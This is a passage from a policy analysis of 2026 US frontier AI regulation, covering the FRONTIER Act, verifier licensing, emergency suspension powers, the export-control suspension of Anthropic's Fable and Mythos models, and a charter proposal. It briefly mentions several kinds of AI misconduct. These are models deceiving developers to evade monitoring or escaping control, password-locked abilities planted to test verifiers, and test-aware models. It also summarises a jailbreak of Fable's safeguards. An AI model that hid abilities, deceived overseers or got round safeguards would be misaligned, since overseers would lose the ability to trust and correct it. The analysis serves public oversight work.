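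A government could adopt all of these rules for AI, collecting fees from developers and assigning each a verifier. ARI proposes a partial version, in which a second verifier is assigned alongside the one the developer chose. Assignment would end most of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted, unless the government gave more work to better-performing verifiers. Assignment also has powerful opponents. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC did not adopt the idea.

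The Gujarat rules depended on repeat measurements, and somebody has to make them for AI too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that inspects the firms auditing listed companies and publishes much of what it finds. SB 813 has no routine inspection of this kind.

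An AI regulator could test verifiers without waiting for an accident by giving them models with planted flaws, such as the password-locked abilities that Salvador discussed. Officials could give each verifier 20 such models a year, mixed in with ordinary work. Birch would find about 18 and Cedar about six, a difference too large to be luck. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a verifier that talks to a developer's staff every week would probably recognise a model that came from somewhere else. But the tests would give the government evidence for revoking a licence, and if officials published the scores, a developer that hired Cedar would have to explain why.

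## The FRONTIER Act and the rival drafts of 2026

California will designate private verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. The leading federal bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, would require it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill combines published safety plans, licensed verifiers and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model in an emergency. It does not require models to be licensed, so a developer could train and release one without anyone's approval. The House had not voted on the bill by early December, and Trahan was rewriting it.

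### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. That draft also covered workforce training, fraud and research funding, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act.

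The rules changed a lot in seven weeks. The June column below comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July column comes from the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Three tiers, set by revenue and spending |
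| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Every large developer | Only the top tier |
| Administrator | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, with no sum authorised |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| State laws | No state rules on how companies build models | No new state duties on developers in three subject areas |
| Expiry | After three years unless Congress renews it | None |

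Trahan's office did not mention any power to suspend a model when it listed the June draft's safety requirements. In July, provisions on that power made up about a fifth of the bill.

### Who would be covered

A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers the objection that thresholds ignore later training.

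The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending, counted over the previous three years and including affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

A company has to meet both tests to move up. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, which requires no safety framework, audit or verifier. The bill's quarterly reports on internal use start only in the middle tier, so officials might hear very little about such a company until something went wrong. A simple amendment would make spending alone sufficient.

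The under secretary may raise the thresholds, which protects smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, but may not lower them. If better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring its developer into the scheme.

### Frameworks, disclosures and incident reports

Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, starting a year after the bill became law. The framework would explain:

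- which thresholds the company uses to decide that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, and how it tests for them
- how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally
- how it protects the weights, responds to incidents and uses outside assessors

The under secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. This improves on California's 2025 law, under which a company can comply fully with a weak framework. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

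Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the developer had followed the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Developers in all three tiers would have to publish a report on each new model, covering its intended uses, their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results of those assessments. A developer could publish the report on the day of release, so nobody outside the company would have to see it beforehand.

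A substantially modified model also needs a report. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. This definition covers new tools more clearly than new training, because a developer that retrained a model but kept the same product around it might argue that the deployment had not changed. The under secretary would have to settle this in regulations.

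Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The term covers theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights, loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

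Breaking any of these duties could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines would equal about a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but a much smaller share for one many times bigger. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue for the penalties, though a federal lawsuit would put theirs on hold. Trahan's office argued in June that shared enforcement keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure.

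Large developers would also have to register. The bill would forbid them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they had paid a fee and had a current statement of their owners, offices and contacts on file. Unlike a licensing authority, the under secretary would have no power to refuse a complete filing. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI would be fined $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for not registering.

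### The licensed verifiers

Each very large developer would have to hire a private verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. The under secretary would license verifiers based on a plan describing their methods, staff and subcontractors, and on proof that they are independent of the AI industry. Each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which creates conflicts of interest. In June, Trahan's office defended private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator.

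The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices generally are good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would have to report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it.

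Suppose a verifier delivers a report on 1 March. The under secretary and the developer get it on the same day, so the two companies cannot quietly negotiate the findings after delivery. The developer has until 15 March to tell the verifier how it will respond to each recommended correction, and the verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later learns something that invalidates its findings, it must say so within seven days. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

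A developer that disagreed with the verifier's report could still release its model. The bill fines a company for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but does not clearly require the company to make the corrections. It requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that instruction appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and a developer would argue that it does not apply to developers. The main pressure would come from publicity and from the under secretary, who would have a signed opinion that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

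Verifiers also apply an unusual standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Most of the other proposals set standards based only on danger, so this one is closer to the way the FDA evaluates a drug. But the FDA has trial results for both benefits and risks, while a verifier would have to rely on a sales forecast for the benefits and a guess for the risk.

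In a hypothetical example, a model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. A model with half that chance of disaster and $2 billion in expected benefits would fail, because its expected loss is $5 billion. It seems wrong to accept the more dangerous model and reject the safer one, and the people harmed in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit. A fixed limit on risk, applied alongside the comparison of benefits and losses, would address the first problem.

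The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a reason, since no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but it leaves the under secretary as the only check on a lax verifier. The bill requires a verifier's licence to be revoked if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored it. This rule is sound, but it works only if somebody notices the failure.

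The timetable also depends on officials. Developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the under secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If the department took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verifier the next day, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment. If it never licensed a verifier, the duty would never begin, and a department short of money could let that happen without announcing a decision.

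### The power to suspend a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving someone help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

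The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. Read literally, the definition would cover any model that currently poses a foreseeable and material risk on that scale. A court might well read it more narrowly, given what "imminent" normally means, and Congress should say which reading it intends.

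The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before the order was issued, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decided there was no time. The order would take effect the day it was served. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. However, the secretary or an officer appointed by the secretary would run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own order.

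The provisional order would lapse by 16 July at the latest. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, into mid-October, and could renew the final order any number of times with a new finding each time. The developer could ask a court to review the evidence only after a final order, although it could raise constitutional claims earlier. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear the case and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

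A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the facts justified it. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give the government 72 hours to go to court. A period between the two would probably be enough for officials to prepare a case.

The order would also cover versions made by fine-tuning or merging the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape the order by renaming the model. Anyone bound by the order who broke it would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators would face up to ten years in prison. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them independently, so for an openly published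 model the power is useful only before publication.

Under the same section, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), presents this limit together with the hearing, the court review and regular reports to Congress.

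### A gate or a stop power

A licensing requirement and an emergency stop power can both block a model's release. Under a licensing requirement, the developer must persuade an official before going ahead, whereas under a stop power the developer can go ahead unless an official acts.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier models. If testers cannot agree whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, a gate like Salvador's holds the model back until the developer can show that it does not. The FRONTIER Act allows the release unless the commerce secretary can support a finding that the model does give such help, and the secretary must gather that support from the developer, which knows far more about the model.

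The difference also matters when officials are short of staff, distracted or under political pressure. If a regulator must approve each model before it can proceed, doing nothing blocks them all, and developers will complain loudly until somebody fixes the problem. Where the regulator only has a power to stop models, the same inaction lets them all proceed, and nobody outside may notice. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, had ample power to intervene but waited.

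The argument for the stop power is that it doesn't delay harmless models. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and a gate takes 60 days. The gate holds up 19 harmless models for a total of 1,140 days to catch the dangerous one, and catches it only if the reviewers recognise the danger. If pre-release tests are as weak as Salvador's critics and the problem of test-aware models suggest, the gate may catch little more than the stop power does. Whatever the numbers, the choice depends on how much harm the dangerous model could do before anyone reacted, and whether anyone could undo it. That favours a gate for publishing weights and a stop power for a model that runs on its developer's own computers.

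### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Senate talks

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

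A developer would therefore have to wait before release but would not need permission. The wait still has some value, because a company that learned of a serious flaw during it would find releasing the model embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. The FRONTIER Act has no such pause, but it does have an emergency power that OpenAI's blueprint lacks, and the two provisions could easily be combined. The deadline is the blueprint's weak point, because an understaffed CAISI would be most likely to miss it on the most complicated models. OpenAI proposes to address this by giving CAISI permanent funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers before the requirement starts.

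The blueprint also paid more attention to automated AI research than the July bill did. OpenAI said the risk of AI systems speeding up their own development may be the defining governance problem of the coming decade, and that officials lack reliable ways to measure it. It wanted certified outside assessors to check developers' measurements periodically. It also opposed blanket protection from liability for severe harms, a stricter position than the FRONTIER Act takes toward verifiers.

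Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In July Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that would have the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Under the draft bill the company was reportedly circulating in October, only a federal judge could order a halt. The burden would be on the government, and it would be heavier than under the FRONTIER Act because officials would first have to convince someone outside their own department. This would protect developers against politically motivated orders. Whether it would work in an emergency depends on how quickly the judge could act and how much secret technical evidence the court could absorb in that time.

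In the Senate, the measure that Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were discussing in September starts with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Once the commerce secretary asked for proof of those precautions, the developer would have to justify itself, as a licence applicant does. It could carry on until then, so this is not a gate either. The negotiators also considered letting the government block unsafe models, which would be a gate only if developers had to wait for an answer, and otherwise another stop power.

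### State law and the November revision

Section 9, the most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act, would pre-empt some state regulation of AI. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. They could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children, control their own purchases and enforce general laws.

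The obvious argument for it is cost. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach, and that conflicting rules weigh most on small businesses. The CCIA puts the saving to the federal government at about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on the CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so a bill limited to three kinds of duty aimed at catastrophic risk would save only a small part of that sum, even if the assumptions were right.

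The FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties is broader than a uniform rulebook needs. The federal duties apply only to companies above 10^26 operations, but the ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not make a smaller developer disclose its catastrophic risks, even though no federal rule would require that disclosure. The ban also covers any state rule on catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain certification or other approval before release. The Act would thus create no licensing requirement and would prevent states from creating one. The ban would probably also cover Governor Newsom's idea of compulsory verifiers inside California's frontier developers.

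The bill's timing might also leave developers temporarily with neither state nor federal duties, because the ban has no delayed start, while the main federal duties begin a year after enactment and verification later still. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases for state laws to stand until their replacements were ready. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that the replacements might never arrive. According to its account of the sponsors' summary, the bill would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and a court could then strike down part of the federal version.

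The same article criticized the loss of the June draft's whistleblower protections. The bill sets up a confidential channel through which anyone, including a developer's employees, can report an incident, but it does not stop the developer from firing employees who do. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* separately objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the bill's rules. The channel is for safety incidents, so an employee who saw a company ignore its own framework might have nowhere to report it. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, the lack of protection from retaliation looks like one of the bill's more important faults and the easiest to repair.

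Opposition to pre-emption comes from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter" when the June draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, accepts federal rules for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but told the December panel that three years is a lifetime in AI. His objection applies more strongly to the July text, which is narrower but has no expiry date.

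On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace the ban with a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but keeping those that protect people better than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. They also report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

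The self-improvement audits would close the largest gap in the July bill, at least for companies large enough to be subject to them. Most of the bill's disclosures are due when a model is released, but a model that does research inside the company that developed it may never be released. The audits' effect will depend on whether they measure the things ARI listed, such as how much of the AI's work people check.

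The floor also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Fiefia's own bill, which failed in Utah this year, shows the difficulty. It would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, against 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but it would also have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A court would have to compare such a law with the federal act either clause by clause or as a whole. Comparing clause by clause is more predictable, and Congress could require it in one sentence. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave the rest to ordinary conflict rules. Companies would then have less reason to fear stricter state laws, but they would face stricter federal ones.

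In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse in January, when this Congress ends. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House, enough to pass Trahan's version without Republican help. She will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where her floor on state law may lose her the Republicans whom the July bill was written to attract. But few senators may insist on the ban, since they voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

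## The informal release controls of June 2026

None of these bills was law in June 2026, when the Trump administration caused Anthropic to withdraw two new models with an export control letter and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third with a request. For a few weeks the United States had something close to a licensing gate, but no statute set out who had to apply, what they had to show or how quickly officials had to answer.

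### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broad order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

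The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The test would have a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could find out whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

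The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. It puts no limit on how long those partners might then have the model before everyone else. The test covers only hacking, so a model unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would fall outside the order.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so it is not a general promise not to license. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and a third states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. The Commerce Department therefore kept its export control powers, and it used them ten days later.

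### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies whose software called the models automatically could lose service even if all their staff were American.

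According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details.

The two sides also disagreed about what had prompted it. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities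 that were already known.

Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat most of the comparison.

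Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos, and the permission covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless coding requests.

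According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. These undertakings resemble the conditions on a licence.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

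On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

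Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had waited 12 days, and nobody has reported a legal order requiring it to wait.

The voluntary framework was due at the start of August, and a White House official said it was ready by then, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that companies that met officials on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The test scores and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web reported that the framework itself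 is not, so secrecy law does not explain why the administration withheld it.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). Excluding open models makes the scheme easier to run, since giving trusted partners a head start is less useful once everyone can download the weights. But it also leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most.

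### The unanswered questions

No model officially needs permission, but a developer with a closed model that is good at hacking has reason to ask for it. The developer cannot look up the threshold and may have to rely on the NSA to find out whether its model is above it.

The government has not publicly stated what evidence it requires to restrict a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards it could apply. The first restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available tools do not. The second restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if rival products have it too. Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on the first. The second is easier to administer, and there is a serious argument for it, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. It would also cover nearly every frontier model.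 Anthropic separately objected that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing models on that ground would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The criteria would give both sides something definite to argue about, but a developer should not set the score at which its own product comes off the market.

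The published rules also set no deadline for officials to make decisions. The order caps the government's early access at 30 days, but it does not treat silence from officials as approval. The public accounts of Lutnick's letter mention no expiry date, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse or need replacing. The order creates no enforceable rights on which to base an appeal, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

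Nobody has announced who would monitor a model after release, or whether an updated version would need another review. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, but that is the company's own policy.

The government showed that it can withdraw permission with a letter from one department. The models went offline the day the letter was sent. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the decision or needed to.

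### Licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The government sets a secret standard, helps choose who gets early access and decides when the public may have the model. What happened to Anthropic may deter other developers from declining to take part. ARI also called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

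Under the usual meaning of a licence, the description fits Fable and Mythos but not GPT-5.6. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users for 18 days, whereas OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported, could have refused. The think tank's case therefore depends on whether the threat of export controls backs the voluntary scheme. Kessler came close to confirming that it does when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order.

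The think tank goes too far when it describes the administration as individually approving new frontier models, because the public evidence covers only one summer and two companies. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more about abuse, because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after designating the company a "supply chain risk". A president could delay one company's model while letting a rival's through, or give one political party's committee early access and not the other's. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the standard and the partner list are secret.

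Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing body in another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute and to follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

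### What export control law can reach

The letter was an "is informed" notice, with which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something. Such notices take effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in a short list of countries, but the letter restricted every foreign national.

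Export rules cover technology as well as goods. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that such a control might cover.

- **The weights.** These fit best, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave its developer's servers, so the control would mostly hit the developer's foreign staff, including researchers needed to fix the problem.
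- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberweapon. Lutnick's letter named the models, however, and not any kind of answer.
- **Any use of the model.** The letter went this far, on the weakest legal footing.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the last claim is weak. To count as a deemed export, technology must be "released", and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who types a question into Fable sees only the reply, not the model's weights or code.

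The government's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. A court could infer from the bill that present law does not cover remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

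Even a valid export control would be a poor substitute for a release licence because it applies only to foreigners. Fable became unavailable to Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. A developer that verified its users' citizenship could have kept selling to Americans, including criminals. The control would also do nothing about a model that causes harm inside its developer's own systems. Commerce would have trouble controlling published models too, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

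### A gate with no supervisor behind it

The government had tested Fable before its launch. Anthropic says that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Three days after release, another company's report led Commerce to restrict the model anyway. Hoefer says the process lacked a published standard linking test findings to consequences. Without one, Anthropic could not have learned from the tests whether it was safe to launch, and officials had no agreed result to cite when they changed course.

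They also had no examiners at Anthropic who could establish the facts. The central dispute was whether Fable gave attackers anything that weaker models did not. A standing team with access to the model, like the one in ARI's plan, could probably have run Amazon's technique on Fable and a few rivals within days. Instead the two sides argued in public while the product, which Anthropic says had hundreds of millions of users, stayed offline. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that finding is hard to reconcile with treating the matter as an emergency.

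The letter worked quickly. A jailbreak as serious as the one Sacks described would justify switching a model off the same day, and few of the statutory proposals could do that without an emergency clause. Nobody knows whether the suspension prevented an attack, and 18 days is too short to show how developers would adapt to such a system over years. The episode is weak evidence against licensing by statute, since most of its faults came from the lack of a deadline, a hearing and a published test, which Congress could supply. The FRONTIER Act includes a deadline and a hearing for its emergency orders.

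Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By early December, neither the Treasury-backed plan for a regulator nor the White House accord had produced a statute on the government's control of releases. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable and Mythos, but BIS could still send another letter.

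## The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, by comparison, restricted two models from one company. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) sets out charter terms covering safety, competition, privacy, copyright and labour, a wider range than in any other proposal from 2023 to 2026.

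The National AI Charter Act is a policy framework, though Jayapal and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, call it a bill. She had not introduced a bill by the end of November, so some of the proposal's largest questions are still open.

### The terms of a charter

Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage the federal tests. Charter fees would pay for the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

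Valuation is an odd test for a safety regime because it reflects what investors hope to earn, not how dangerous a company's models are. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would apply to the authority, while a highly valued firm selling transcription software might have to go to Congress. A valuation threshold makes more sense if the main aim is to control economic power.

Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years. They can change greatly in that time (OpenAI was less than a year old in October 2016), so most of the checking would have to happen between renewals. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Perjury covers only statements that the signer knows to be false, but the framework would also give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm.

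Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The other directors could usually outvote these three, but they would read the board papers, which would make it harder for management to hide a safety dispute. An independent chief safety officer would also report to the board. The role resembles that of a bank's chief risk officer, a post that Silicon Valley Bank left empty for about eight months in 2022.

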